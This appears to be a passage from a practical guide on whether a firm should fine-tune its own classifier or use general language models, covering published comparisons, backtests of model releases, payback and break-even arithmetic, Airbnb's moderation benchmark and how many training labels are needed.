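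In political science, a specialist model has kept a small lead over a general one. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher, 2026) compared models at sorting descriptions of terrorist incidents into nine types of attack. ConfliBERT, a model trained on writing about armed conflict, got 79.34% right. ModernBERT, a general model with 149 million weights, got 75.46% after Meher fine-tuned it on about 170,000 labelled incidents from before 2017. Meher tested it on later incidents, which is how a firm would use such a model.

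The two were almost equal on common types such as bombings and kidnappings. Meher attributes the gap mainly to hijackings, barricade incidents and unarmed assaults. Those types make up only 1.7% of the test labels, so missed cases among them can't account for a gap of nearly four points. Some of the gap may come from common incidents that ModernBERT wrongly tagged as rare types. Its training weighted a missed hijacking about 136 times as heavily as a missed bombing, which would encourage these false alarms.

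Meher argues that the benefit of training on a field's own text shrinks as general models improve. Google trained the original BERT on about 3.3 billion tokens in 2018, while ModernBERT was trained on 2 trillion, which must have included a lot of conflict reporting. The study tested only one pair of models at one date, so it can't measure that shrinkage, but the argument is reasonable for any subject with plenty of public text.

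The next general model is less likely to close the gap for the kitchen firm. Next year's model will have been trained on more medicine and more news, but not on the firm's rule that an overdue return outranks a double charge. The same goes for C3 AI's internal code. A better model may need fewer examples to learn such a rule, so a lead based on private conventions can still shrink, but the firm will always have to supply the rule somehow.

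A specialised model can also remain useful after losing its accuracy lead because it is cheaper to run. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, which describes Google's MedGemma, reports that the most expensive general model in the comparison had 500 times the computing cost of MedGemma's 4-billion-weight version.

### The dispute over clinical tools

In June 2026 two studies compared how well specialised AI tools and general models serve doctors, with opposite results. Both included OpenEvidence, a widely used service that answers clinical questions with references.

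Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a hospital group in New York, published their study in *Nature Medicine*. Spichak, in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 beat both OpenEvidence and its rival UpToDate Expert AI. The study began with 500 questions from two public benchmarks, and three AI models graded the answers. Reviewers objected that the general models had probably seen the answers in training, so the researchers added 100 real questions from physicians and had physicians rate the answers.

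*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Physicians saw two unlabelled answers side by side and chose the better one or called it a tie. OpenEvidence's win difference on accuracy (the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost) was +24.7 points. Claude and Gemini were close to zero, and GPT-5.5 scored −21.1.

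| | Oermann and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Better rated | General models | OpenEvidence |
| Source of real questions | A hospital's ChatGPT service | OpenEvidence's users |
| Number of real questions | 100 | 620 |
| Physicians | 12, from one institution | 149, from 36 states |
| Rating method | Each answer alone, on a four-point scale | Two answers side by side |
| Physicians matched to questions by specialty | Not reported | Yes |
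| Possible conflict of interest | OpenEvidence says the researchers had asked for access to build a competing product | OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians |

Oermann stands by the study and says the researchers disclosed their relevant interests. None of the researchers in the other study works for OpenEvidence, and they chose their statistical analysis in advance.

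In both studies, the real questions came from users of the kind of system that won. Doctors may take a question to whichever tool handles it well, so a test built from those questions would favour that tool. This can't be the whole explanation, because OpenEvidence also won on questions from HealthBench, which OpenAI created, though its accuracy lead shrank to 14.1 points.

The choice of physicians may also have affected the results. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 completed the survey. About half of those 149 already had OpenEvidence accounts. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy was 33.8 points among account holders and 22.6 among the rest.

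Two other comparisons also gave conflicting results. In *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, a blinded multicentre study, physicians rated ChatGPT-5 Thinking above two medical systems, OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed. In the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, two medical systems, Baichuan-M4 and OpenEvidence, ranked first and second of ten. But OpenEvidence scored only 0.449 against 0.446 for the general model Kimi K3, and the researchers accessed OpenEvidence through its website, unlike the other models.

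None of the comparisons shows whether training a model on medicine is worthwhile, because OpenEvidence is a complete product and they don't separate the effect of its training from that of its sources or instructions. Feng and colleagues gave the general models web search but little prompting for clinical work, and say that tuning the prompts might have improved the results. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a Boston teaching hospital, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case.

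Even an honest evaluation by a vendor may give the kitchen firm the wrong answer, because the vendor picks the test and uses messages from its own customers.

### Running a backtest

The firm can measure how fast general models are improving at its own task. A backtest runs the same test set on several past releases of a model family. The work goes like this:

1. Choose the last four releases of a family at roughly the same size and price. Makers retire old models, so the firm may have to settle for those still on offer, or use an open-weight family whose old versions it can still download.
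2. Give each release the same amount of prompt tuning on the development set, for example the same number of attempts with an optimiser such as GEPA. Keep today's prompt as a second, unchanged version.
3. Run every release on the same test messages with both prompts, at a low and a high effort setting.
4. Record the error rate, the cost and the answer to each message, then plot the errors against release dates.

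The tuned and untuned curves may look quite different. Yu and colleagues' results correspond to an untuned curve, and a firm that plotted only that one could conclude that the models had stopped improving when its prompt was just a poor fit for them. If the tuned curve falls while the untuned one fluctuates, the models are improving, but the firm will have to redo its prompt at each upgrade to benefit.

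The exercise is worth repeating with a second maker's models. The firm can buy from either maker, so the lowest error rate available at each date is the one that matters.

### Reading the curve

Suppose the releases came out six months apart and, with tuned prompts, got 28%, 22%, 18% and 15% of messages wrong. Over three upgrades, the errors fell to 15/28 of their original level, so each release kept on average

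(15 / 28)^(1/3) = 0.81

of the errors of the one before. If that continues, the next release will get 12.2% wrong and the one after it 9.9%. General models would then match the trained model's 10% in about a year. The firm should compare that year with the trained model's payback time, the months it takes for the gain to cover the cost of building it.

This estimate is probably too optimistic about general models, because some messages have no clear answer. If 5% of messages are too ambiguous to sort reliably, better models can remove only the errors above that 5%. These fell from 23% to 17%, 13% and 10%, so about 76% of them remained after each release. The forecast error rates for the next three releases become 12.6%, 10.7% and 9.3%, and the trained model stays ahead until the third, in about a year and a half.

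A forecast from four data points is shaky in any case. With 500 test messages, each error rate has a margin of three or four percentage points either way, about as large as the change from one release to the next. By Kotawala's formula, confirming a fall from 18% to 15% would take about 1,000 messages, assuming that on 12% of them one release is right and the other wrong. The firm can still use a rough forecast to choose between training now and waiting six months for another data point.

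If the error rate stays flat across releases, the firm should look at individual messages. Suppose all four releases get about 15% wrong, and 60 of the 75 errors each one makes are the same. The firm should recheck those 60 labels, then try adding the correct documents and more examples to the prompt. If the labels are right and a small model trained on past messages gets 10% wrong, the firm has the strongest reason to train, because training on the examples improves accuracy in a way that better general models haven't matched. But if every release gets 9% wrong and experienced clerks disagree on 8% of messages, there is little room to improve and the firm should spend its money elsewhere.

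An erratic curve may be noise, so the firm should first check whether the jumps are larger than the margins of error. It should then look for answers that its software failed to read, since a new release may add a sentence to its answers or spell a category differently. If large jumps remain, as they did for Qwen in Yu and colleagues' study, past results are a poor guide to the next release. The firm can keep the version that works, test each new one before switching, and avoid any plan that depends on general models reaching a given error rate by a given date.

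A firm with enough labelled messages can also backtest training, by fine-tuning two generations of the same open-weight family on identical data. If the newer base model gives a better trained model, as Meher's argument predicts, general progress improves trained models as well as general ones. The firm would then be wrong to compare next year's general model with this year's trained one, because by then it could have trained a better model on the same messages.

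## Costs and the break-even point

A backtest estimates how long a trained model would stay ahead of a general one. Training pays off if the firm can recover the cost of building the model in that time. A general model costs little to set up, plus a small amount for every message. A trained model costs a lot to build, then roughly the same each month regardless of traffic, so training looks better as volume grows.

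### What a request to a general model costs

Suppose each request contains 1,500 tokens, nearly all of them fixed text defining the 40 categories, and the model writes 100 tokens, enough for a line of reasoning and a category name. The table shows the cost at the late 2026 list prices in Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models*.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of a million requests | With the fixed text cached |
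|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $16,000 | $4,460 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $16,000 | $4,750 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $4,000 | $1,190 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1 / $5 | $2,000 | $590 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $200 | $67 |

The last column reflects prompt caching. The maker stores its processed copy of the text at the start of a prompt and charges less for that text when the next request begins with it. On Sonnet 5.5, cached input costs 5% of the normal price. Storing the text for five minutes costs 25% more than normal, but with steady traffic that adds only about $30 a month. The definitions must come before the customer's message, because any change near the start makes the stored copy unusable. Some makers also set a minimum length for caching, so the firm should check that its prompt qualifies.

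The cheapest models cost one-eightieth as much as the most expensive. Anthropic recommends Haiku 5.5 for classification, which is the kitchen firm's task. Before the firm compares a trained model with Fable 5.2 or Sonnet 5.5, it should find out how many messages Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna gets wrong with a prompt tuned for that model.

Firms pay less if they can wait for answers. Anthropic halves its prices for batches of requests that need no immediate answer. OpenAI gives a 30% discount if it can take up to two hours to respond, and 40% if it can take up to eight. The kitchen firm could probably let an overnight email wait two hours, but not a live chat.

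Retrieval can cost more than the model. OpenAI charges $2.50 per thousand calls to its hosted document search, or $2,500 per million messages at one search per message. Processing four 200-token passages per message would add $1,600 on Sonnet 5.5 or $80 on Haiku 5.5. A firm with this much traffic would probably run its own search software. These costs are a reason to train only if the trained model can work without the documents. A model that needs the current refund policy would still have to retrieve it.

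### What a trained model costs

The firm expects to spend $60,000 on building its model. Of that, $10,000 might go on labels, since two clerks would each label 20,000 messages at 30 seconds a message, which is about 330 hours of work at $30 an hour. Engineering could cost another $45,000, and training runs and tests $5,000. The comparison leaves out the cost of a test set because the firm needs one whichever method it chooses.

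The computing for one training run is often the smallest cost. OpenAI's fine-tuning service, now closed to new users, charges $5 per million training tokens for GPT-4.1 mini, so three passes through 20,000 examples of 100 tokens each would cost $30. Computing costs much more in far larger projects, such as Thomson Reuters' training on its legal archive.

Engineers cost much more. Jobmeerkat's *Principal Machine Learning Engineer- LLM Fine-tuning and Optimization* (2026) reposts an advert in which Airbnb offered $292,000 to $365,000 a year. The firm's $45,000 would cover less than two months of that salary, before taxes and benefits. Most firms would hire someone less senior, but a first project can easily take longer than planned.

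The next cost is servers. Thunder Compute's *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Pricing (November 2026)* (2026) gives an average rental price of $3.27 an hour across nine providers for a graphics processor (GPU) that can run a small model comfortably. Thunder Compute rents out GPUs itself, but anyone can check the list prices it reports. Running one of these GPUs all month costs about $2,400, and adding a second in case the first fails brings the total to about $4,800. If the firm budgets $7,500 a month, that leaves $2,700 for monitoring, fresh labels and repairs, or about a tenth of the salary in Airbnb's advert.

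The firm pays for those GPUs whether or not any messages arrive. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured how much this matters. The cost per million output tokens is

hourly price × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × tokens produced per second).

Patil ran the open-weight model Mixtral 8x7B on two GPUs that cost $13.96 an hour together, with each request producing 256 tokens. At one request a second, a million tokens cost $15.25, more than the price of Claude Sonnet 4.6. At 25 requests a second, the cost fell to $0.87, because a GPU can work on many requests at once. Most public cost calculators either ask the user for a utilisation figure or use an undisclosed 100%, which Patil found understates the cost by a factor of 2.5 to 24 at low to moderate traffic.

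*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) estimated that Magistral Small, an open-weight model running on a $2,000 graphics card, would pay for itself in 0.4 to 3.0 months compared with five commercial models of the time. The estimate assumes 95 million tokens a month, which is 176 hours of running at full speed. A firm with a tenth of that work would need roughly ten times as long, or 4 to 30 months, to break even. Magistral Small also performed worse than four of the five commercial models.

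Two million messages a month averages only 46 a minute, so the kitchen firm's server would be idle most of the time. The firm should therefore treat the server as a fixed monthly cost and not convert it into a price per token.

### The payback formula

The time to recover the build cost is

payback time = build cost / (monthly requests × saving per request − monthly fixed cost).

The saving per request is the general model's cost minus whatever one more request costs on the trained model, which is almost nothing while the server has room. Against a general model that costs $0.004 a request, such as Sonnet 5.5 without caching, ten million requests a month give

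60,000 / (10,000,000 × 0.004 − 7,500) = 60,000 / 32,500 = 1.8 months.

At two million requests a month, the saving is $8,000 and servers and upkeep cost $7,500, so the monthly gain is $500 and payback takes 120 months. Below 1,875,000 requests a month, the saving doesn't cover servers and upkeep.

A firm close to that threshold can't rely on the result, because a small change in any figure changes it greatly. At two million requests, cutting the fixed cost to $6,500 would shorten payback from 120 months to 40. If the fixed cost rose to $8,000, the firm would never get its money back.

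The price of the general model matters just as much. The next table keeps the build cost at $60,000 and the monthly cost at $7,500, and gives the payback time in months:

| General model | Cost per request | 2 million requests a month | 10 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.016 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.004 | 120 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, fixed text cached | $0.0012 | never | 14 | 1.2 |
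| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.0002 | never | never | 24 |

Turning on prompt caching lengthens the trained model's payback time at ten million requests from under two months to more than a year. Against Haiku 5.5, the trained model never pays for itself at that volume, because Haiku's whole monthly bill is $2,000. A firm that wants to train a model to cut a large bill should first check whether a cheaper model or a prompt setting would do the same.

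Sending only hard messages to an expensive model has a similar effect. If the kitchen firm cut its costs to 7% of Fable 5.2's, as Nambiar did with a frontier model in banking, its cost per request would fall from $0.016 to about $0.0011. The payback time at ten million requests would then rise from 12 days to 16 months, not counting the hours spent setting up the routing.

Model prices also fall while the firm is waiting to recover its investment. Kaliaperumal compared GPT-5.6 Luna, a budget model that OpenAI released in July 2026 at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, with GPT-5.5, a flagship that was 11 weeks older and five times as expensive. Luna did better on 7 of 10 tests of agentic and professional work, but worse on 14 of the 23 tests overall. By November, GPT-6 Luna cost a tenth as much as GPT-5.6 Luna for input and a twelfth as much for output. Prices for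 top models have fallen more slowly. Anthropic charges 20% less for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1.

Suppose the firm handles five million requests a month at $0.004 each, which gives a payback time of 4.8 months. If the general model's price halves after three months, the firm will have recovered $37,500 by then, but its monthly gain from the trained model will drop from $12,500 to $2,500, so recovering the remaining $22,500 will take nine more months.

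### Fewer errors and faster answers

The calculations so far omit the savings from the trained model's five-point lead in accuracy. If a clerk on $30 an hour takes 30 seconds to read and forward a message misdirected by a wrong label, each error costs $0.25. Preventing five errors per hundred messages then saves 0.05 × $0.25, or $0.0125 a message, about three times the full cost of a request to Sonnet 5.5.

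The formula needs only a larger saving per request:

saving per request = general model's cost + errors avoided per request × cost of an error + value of time saved.

At two million requests a month, the saving becomes $0.0165 a message and the monthly gain $25,500, which shortens payback from 120 months to 2.4. Payback against Haiku 5.5 still takes only 3.4 months if Haiku also has a 15% error rate, so a firm with costly errors can justify training even when general models cost very little.

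The result therefore depends on how well the firm has measured the accuracy gain, which could be from 1 to 9 points given only 500 test messages. Against Haiku 5.5 at two million messages, a 9-point gain would pay back in 1.6 months and a 1-point gain never would. Labelling another 1,500 test messages would cost about $750 at the same clerks' rates, far less than a $60,000 mistake. The firm should also time some clerks forwarding messages, because the $0.25 forwarding cost affects the result as much as the five-point gain does.

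Speed is harder to price. In Airbnb's tests, two leading general models took about 0.9 seconds to answer and a small trained model took 0.035. For most of the kitchen firm's traffic, the faster answer is worth nothing, because the messages are in a queue and nobody is waiting for their labels. If a clerk did wait for each answer, the time saved would be worth $0.007 a message and would cut the firm's original break-even time from 120 months to about four. Even that assumes the clerk could use the extra 0.9 seconds, and nobody does much useful work in that time.

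When a system has a fixed time limit, a general model that misses it can't be used, whatever its price. The firm has to compare its trained model with the best model that is fast enough.

### Airbnb's benchmark

Gibson and Elmalaha published a comparison of this kind in November 2026. Before publishing users' text, Airbnb checks it for violations of its policy on price and payment transparency. The system receives thousands of requests a minute and must return a score within 200 milliseconds. A false alarm stops a legitimate user from publishing.

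The researchers fine-tuned Gemma4-E2B, a small open-weight model from Google with about 2 billion effective weights, on hundreds of thousands of examples. They tested it against general models on a weighted set of 10,000 other examples. Unless noted otherwise, every model got the same prompt of about 400 words. The open-weight models all ran on one GPU of the kind in Thunder Compute's price list.

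Their main measure was F1, which is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of flagged items that really break the policy, and recall is the share of violations that the model flags. Training raised the small model's F1 from 0.563 to 0.902. GPT-6.1 Sol had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.96, which works out at about 0.88. The trained model's median response time was 35 milliseconds, and 99% of its answers arrived within about 85. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had medians of about 900 milliseconds, with the slowest 1% of answers taking several seconds. More reasoning didn't make the general models noticeably more accurate.

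Gibson and Elmalaha also wrote a 2,700-word prompt with worked examples and common false alarms. With it, the commercial models that write out their answers gained one to three points and roughly matched the trained model, but they were still far too slow. The models that met the time limit gained only a little. So without the limit, a better prompt would have removed most of the trained model's accuracy advantage, and the choice would have depended on cost.

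The comparison slightly favours the trained model in one respect. For models that return a score, Gibson and Elmalaha tried every cut-off on the test data and reported the best F1, while most commercial models gave only a single verdict. This advantage is probably small with 10,000 examples, and they report that other measures ranked the models in nearly the same order.

A score is useful in itself. Airbnb can raise the cut-off when false alarms are costly and lower it when missed violations are. If a false alarm costs F and a missed violation costs M, the cheapest policy is to flag an item when the probability p of a violation satisfies

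p × M > (1 − p) × F, that is, p > F / (F + M).

If blocking a legitimate user does four times as much harm as missing a violation, the cut-off for blocking is 0.8. If failing to spot an injury report costs the kitchen firm $500 and sending an ordinary complaint to the safety team costs $5, the firm should flag any message with more than a 1% chance of being an injury report. These cut-offs work only if the scores are accurate, meaning that about 80% of the items scored 0.8 are violations. The firm can check that on labelled messages and rescale the scores if necessary.

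A general model that answers only "true" or "false" has a fixed balance between false alarms and misses unless someone rewrites the prompt. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, makes the same argument in favour of small trained classifiers, which give a probability for every category.

Kaliaperumal had a small model answer 100 school maths problems several times and used the agreement among the answers, along with other signals, to estimate which were right. The model got 62 of the 100 right, but 47 of the 50 that the estimate ranked highest. This method needs several requests for each question. Decision models, which return a probability without writing any text, are another option. TypeSafe's Jev was the most accurate untrained model that answered within 100 milliseconds in Airbnb's test. LiteLLM, which makes software for sending requests to different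 models, found Jev 5.4 times as fast as Claude Haiku at sorting requests by difficulty, and 96% cheaper. However, the two models gave the same answer only 79% of the time, and nobody independent had checked which labels were correct.

### What Airbnb's break-even figure leaves out

Gibson and Elmalaha calculate that Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol are cheaper than a dedicated GPU only below about 15 to 30 requests a minute, or 650,000 to 1.3 million a month. At Airbnb's volume, these two models cost roughly a hundred times as much as the GPU. Gibson and Elmalaha's assumption that 71% of the input is cached, more than Airbnb saw, favours the commercial models.

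But the only cost included for the trained classifier is the rent of one GPU. The comparison leaves out the cost of labelling hundreds of thousands of examples, engineers, a spare server and retraining. Airbnb also had GLOWC, its internal software for training classifiers, and can spread that cost over many of them. A firm doing this for the first time would have to build or buy something similar.

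Including the missing costs raises the break-even point roughly as follows. One GPU rents for about $2,400 a month, and using the kitchen firm's monthly cost of $7,500 instead multiplies the break-even traffic by about three, to between 47 and 94 requests a minute. Spreading the $60,000 build cost over a year adds $5,000 a month and raises the range to between 80 and 160. Airbnb handles thousands of requests a minute, so it would still be above break-even. The kitchen firm handles two million messages a month, or 46 a minute, so it would be below break-even.

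The break-even volume also depends on which general model the trained one replaces. Cheaper commercial models, including GPT-6 Luna and Jev, cost nearly five times as much as the GPU at Airbnb's volume, so the GPU would break even with them at about a fifth of that volume, probably several hundred requests a minute. These models were less accurate than the trained one, so a firm would have to decide what the extra accuracy was worth.

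Valdes Gonzalez found a similar gap on four public classification tests, such as sorting news stories by topic. Small fine-tuned models matched or often beat GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and were ten to a hundred times cheaper and faster. The cost estimates assume a steadily busy server and leave out the cost of training. Sonnet 4.5 costs 30 times as much per token as Haiku 5.5, so the cost advantage may be much smaller against a current budget model.

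Gibson and Elmalaha themselves recommend a frontier model with a good prompt, rather than training, for tasks that are low-volume or change from week to week.

### How soon payback has to come

The firm should train only if it expects to recover its money well before a general model catches up. That catch-up is a year and a half away in the more cautious of the backtest's two forecasts.

The monthly gain shrinks long before that. Here is what the trained model would earn at two million messages a month, with Haiku 5.5's price and an error cost of $0.25:

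| Months from the start of the project | General model's error rate | Trained model's monthly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 15% | $17,900 |
| 6 to 12 | 12.6% | $5,900 |
| 12 to 18 | 10.7% | −$3,600 |

The simple formula uses only the first row and gives a payback time of 3.4 months. After a year, the trained model is still 0.7 points more accurate, but that lead is worth less than the cost of servers and upkeep, so the firm should switch it off. If the model were ready on the first day, it would have earned $142,800 by then, or $82,800 after the build cost. If it takes four months to build, the firm misses most of the most profitable months and ends only $11,200 ahead. If it takes six months, the firm loses $24,600.

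So build time has to count as well as payback time, and the forecast is too uncertain to leave only a small margin. A cautious firm might require the two together to take less than half the time until general models are expected to catch up. Here they take 7.4 months, which meets that test if general models need 18 months but not if they need only 12, as in the backtest's other forecast. It would be sensible to wait for one more release before committing $60,000, or to find a way to build the model in two months.

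At 50 million messages a month, though, the kitchen firm's model would still save money compared with Sonnet 5.5 without caching, even if both got 10% wrong. Similarly, a general model that matched Airbnb's classifier on F1 would still have to respond within 200 milliseconds. In such cases, a firm should forecast prices and response times as well as errors, and allow for the cost of replacing the model if its supplier retires it.

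## How much training data is needed, and of what kind

The kitchen firm's $60,000 budget includes $10,000 for clerks to label 20,000 messages. The firm chose that number before training a model, so it may be paying for ten times the labels it needs, or for too few. It can use published studies to choose a starting point, but it will need trial runs on its own messages to learn how quickly errors fall as it adds labels.

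### Why the number varies so much

A 2023 model called LIMA made small training sets popular. Its developers fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, an open-weight model from Meta, on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples of good answers. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, reports that LIMA could match or beat models with far more fine-tuning. The usual explanation is that pretraining had already given the model the abilities, and a few examples were enough to bring them out. That is plausible for answering general questions in a helpful format, but it doesn't follow that 1,000 examples will teach a model something new, such as a firm's private categories.

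Later work found that the number of examples needed depends heavily on the task. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on 30 tasks, using between 50 and 5,000 examples per run. Accuracy jumped with the first 50 examples on some tasks, but on others it hardly moved until the training set reached a certain size. Most tasks levelled off before 2,500 to 5,000 examples, but two broad exam-style tests were still below 75% of human performance after 10,000. On the task most like the kitchen firm's, sorting bank customers' queries into 77 types, performance rose from 33% to 93%.

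Accuracy before training was a poor guide to how much data a task needed, since tasks that started equally badly could need very different amounts. Je and Raffel therefore tried to estimate the amount from just 32 labelled examples, chosen from those the model was least confident about. For each one they calculated the direction in which training would push the weights. If the directions agree, learning from one example helps with the others, while conflicting directions mean the task probably contains many separate things to learn. Compared with labelling all 5,000 examples at once, this saved roughly 600 to 2,500 labels per task when the target was 80% to 95% of human performance. At the kitchen firm's 50 cents a message, that is roughly $300 to $1,200, which hardly justifies a week of an engineer's time. The method would be more worthwhile for a hospital that pays doctors to label examples.

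The data needed also depends on the base model. In *Fine-tuning for Better Few Shot Prompting* (2025), a study of grading short written answers, about 150 training examples raised GPT-4o-mini's F1 from 0.68 to 0.73. Llama 3.1 8B did poorly when trained on the initial data and needed extra machine-written examples to improve much.

So does the method. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, started from Jev, the decision model that returns probabilities without any training, and from published methods that mostly had much larger training sets. On 13 classification tasks they gave several approaches the same 500 training labels, plus another 376 to 1,000 for choosing between versions, and measured how much of the gap between Jev and the published method each one closed:

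| Use of the labels | Median share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Rescaling Jev's probabilities | 23% |
| Fine-tuning a small text classifier | 59% |
| Optimising Jev's questions, then rescaling | 72% |
| Training a LoRA adapter on Qwen3.8-27B | 97% |

The 27-billion-parameter model gained the most from 500 labels, but it also costs the most to run. A firm that wants a tiny, fast classifier will probably have to pay for more labels.

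Elsewhere in the study, Jev did worse than the published method on 34 of 46 test sets. The most common cause, on 18 of them, was a labelling convention that can't be inferred from the label's name. In one dataset of hateful posts, annotators also used "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting hate groups, so they gave the label to 150 posts, while Jev gave it to 85. The firm's rule about overdue refunds is the same kind of convention.

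### Starting points for common tasks

For classification and extraction, a few hundred to a few thousand examples is a reasonable first guess. In *Transforming the Voice of the Customer* (2025), a model trained to write down the needs behind customers' comments improved as its training set grew from 75 to 600 examples, then levelled off. *SFT-TA* (2025), on finding themes in text, found that gains levelled off near 300 examples, and larger sets mainly made results steadier from run to run. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), a small model trained on 500 labelled pairs of political texts beat the best prompting approach on one dataset, though it needed more examples by another measure of error. Airbnb used hundreds of thousands of examples.

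Fine-tuning for style can take less data. Ng's *When to Fine-Tune — and When Not To* reports good results with 100 or fewer examples in some applications, and lists imitating a person's way of speaking among the uses that suit fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning can start with few examples because each needs only a question and a way to score the answer, and the model can attempt it many times. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* suggests several dozen to a few hundred examples for a first trial and allows up to 50,000. Amazon's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* recommends checking the scoring on 100 to 200 examples before adding more. Amazon's *Prepare data for open-weight models* sets a range of 100 to 20,000 examples.

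A small dataset can still involve a lot of training. *Cell-o1* (2025) used 6,912 biology puzzles and went through the set 20 times, with five attempts at each puzzle per pass, for a total of about 690,000 scored attempts.

More examples won't help if the task doesn't suit reinforcement fine-tuning. According to OpenAI, qualified people working separately should arrive at the same answers, lucky guesses should rarely earn a reward, and the model must already succeed sometimes, because training can't reinforce correct answers that the model never produces.

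### Fitting a learning curve

The firm can label 2,000 messages first and train the same base model three times, on 500, on 1,000 and on all 2,000, with each smaller set contained in the larger ones. Suppose the three models get 14%, 11.7% and 10% of the test messages wrong. A simple formula often fits such results:

error = a + b / √n.

Here n is the number of training examples, a is the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind, and b sets how much the shortage of examples adds. Because of the square root, four times as many examples halve the part of the error above a. Going from 500 to 2,000 removed 4 points, so that part must have fallen from 8 points to 4. This puts a at 6%, and b at 4 × √2,000, or about 179 with errors in percentage points. The middle run is a check on the fit:

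6 + 179 / √1,000 = 11.7.

At 8,000 examples the formula gives 6 + 179 / √8,000, or 8%. It never goes below 6%.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* suggests a quicker method, which is to train on half the data, then on all of it, and expect each further doubling to bring a similar gain. The firm's last doubling cut the error by 1.7 points, so two more would bring it to 6.6%. Four more after that would bring it to zero, which can't happen while the clerks disagree about some messages. The method is therefore fine for predicting the gain from one doubling but too optimistic for several.

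Forecasts that extend far beyond the available training data are mainly useful for ruling out an approach. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) trained models to predict how groups of people answer opinion polls. A quarter of the data gave 72% to 78% of the total improvement, and the trend lines implied that reaching one target score would take 25 times the full dataset. Even as a rough estimate, that would be enough for most firms to choose another approach.

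### How test-set noise spoils the forecast

With 500 test messages, each of the firm's three error rates has a margin of about 3 points either way. Suppose that, by chance, the first measured rate is one point too high and the last is one point too low, so the true rates are 13% and 11%. The same arithmetic then gives a floor of 9% and a forecast of 10% error at 8,000 examples. If the measurements are off by one point in the opposite directions, the true rates are 15% and 9%, the floor is 3% and the forecast is 6%. One-point errors, well within the margin, can therefore make 6,000 extra labels look either excellent or nearly useless.

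Testing every run on the same, larger set of messages helps. Training also varies from run to run, so the firm should repeat each training-set size with two or three different random selections of examples.

Lucca (2026), in *Train After You Measure*, shows how messy a real curve can be. Lucca sorted one person's emails by type, using a fixed test set of 135 emails and writing down the predictions before any fine-tuning. Two small decision models, with 0.8 and 4 billion weights, competed against a simple statistical classifier that counts words and letter sequences and contains no language model. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over two runs:

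| Training labels | Word-count classifier | 0.8 billion weights | 4 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 68.1 | 49.3 | not run |
| 100 | 70.4 | 67.4 | 69.6 |
| 200 | 74.1 | 70.4 | not run |
| 300 | 73.3 | 77.8 | not run |
| 400 | 75.2 | 78.5 | 77.8 |
| 587 | 73.3 | 74.1 | 76.7 |

These figures don't show whether more labels would help the smaller model. Its score drops after 400 labels, but the drop amounts to about six emails, and a 95% interval on this test is about 15 points wide.

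The word-count classifier performed well. On three yes/no questions about each email, such as whether it needs a reply, it was more accurate on average than both decision models at every number of labels. It also answered in under a millisecond, while the decision models took 306 and 1,681 milliseconds. The kitchen firm should train a word-count classifier on the same 500, 1,000 and 2,000 messages, which takes an afternoon. If it is as accurate as the fine-tuned model at those sizes, the firm can save most of the $60,000.

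### When to stop labelling

Each labelled message costs the firm $0.50. At two million messages a month and $0.25 per error, one point of accuracy is worth $5,000 a month. If the fitted curve is right, the next rounds of labelling look like this:

| Training set grows to | Forecast error | Cost of the new labels | Saving per month | Months to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 8% | $3,000 | $10,000 | 0.3 |
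| 32,000 | 7% | $12,000 | $5,000 | 2.4 |
| 128,000 | 6.5% | $48,000 | $2,500 | 19 |

The trained model would probably stop outperforming general models before the last round paid for itself. A firm with a tenth of the traffic should stop at 8,000, because it would need two years to recover the cost of the next round.

The planned 20,000 labels are therefore reasonable, and on this curve they would bring the error down to 7.3%. But the firm was right to use 10% in its payback calculation, because it has measured 10%, while the 7.3% is only a forecast. It should buy the labels in batches and refit the curve after each. If 4,000 examples give an error of 9.9% instead of the 8.8% the formula predicts, it should check the result on more test messages before paying for the other 16,000.

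### Agreement, rare cases and duplicates

A learning curve that flattens early may be a sign of bad labels. OpenAI warns that if people agreed on only 70% of the text to extract, a model probably can't do much better. Some of the kitchen firm's 6% error floor may come from wrong test labels, and rechecking the messages that the 2,000-example model gets wrong takes less work than labelling thousands more.

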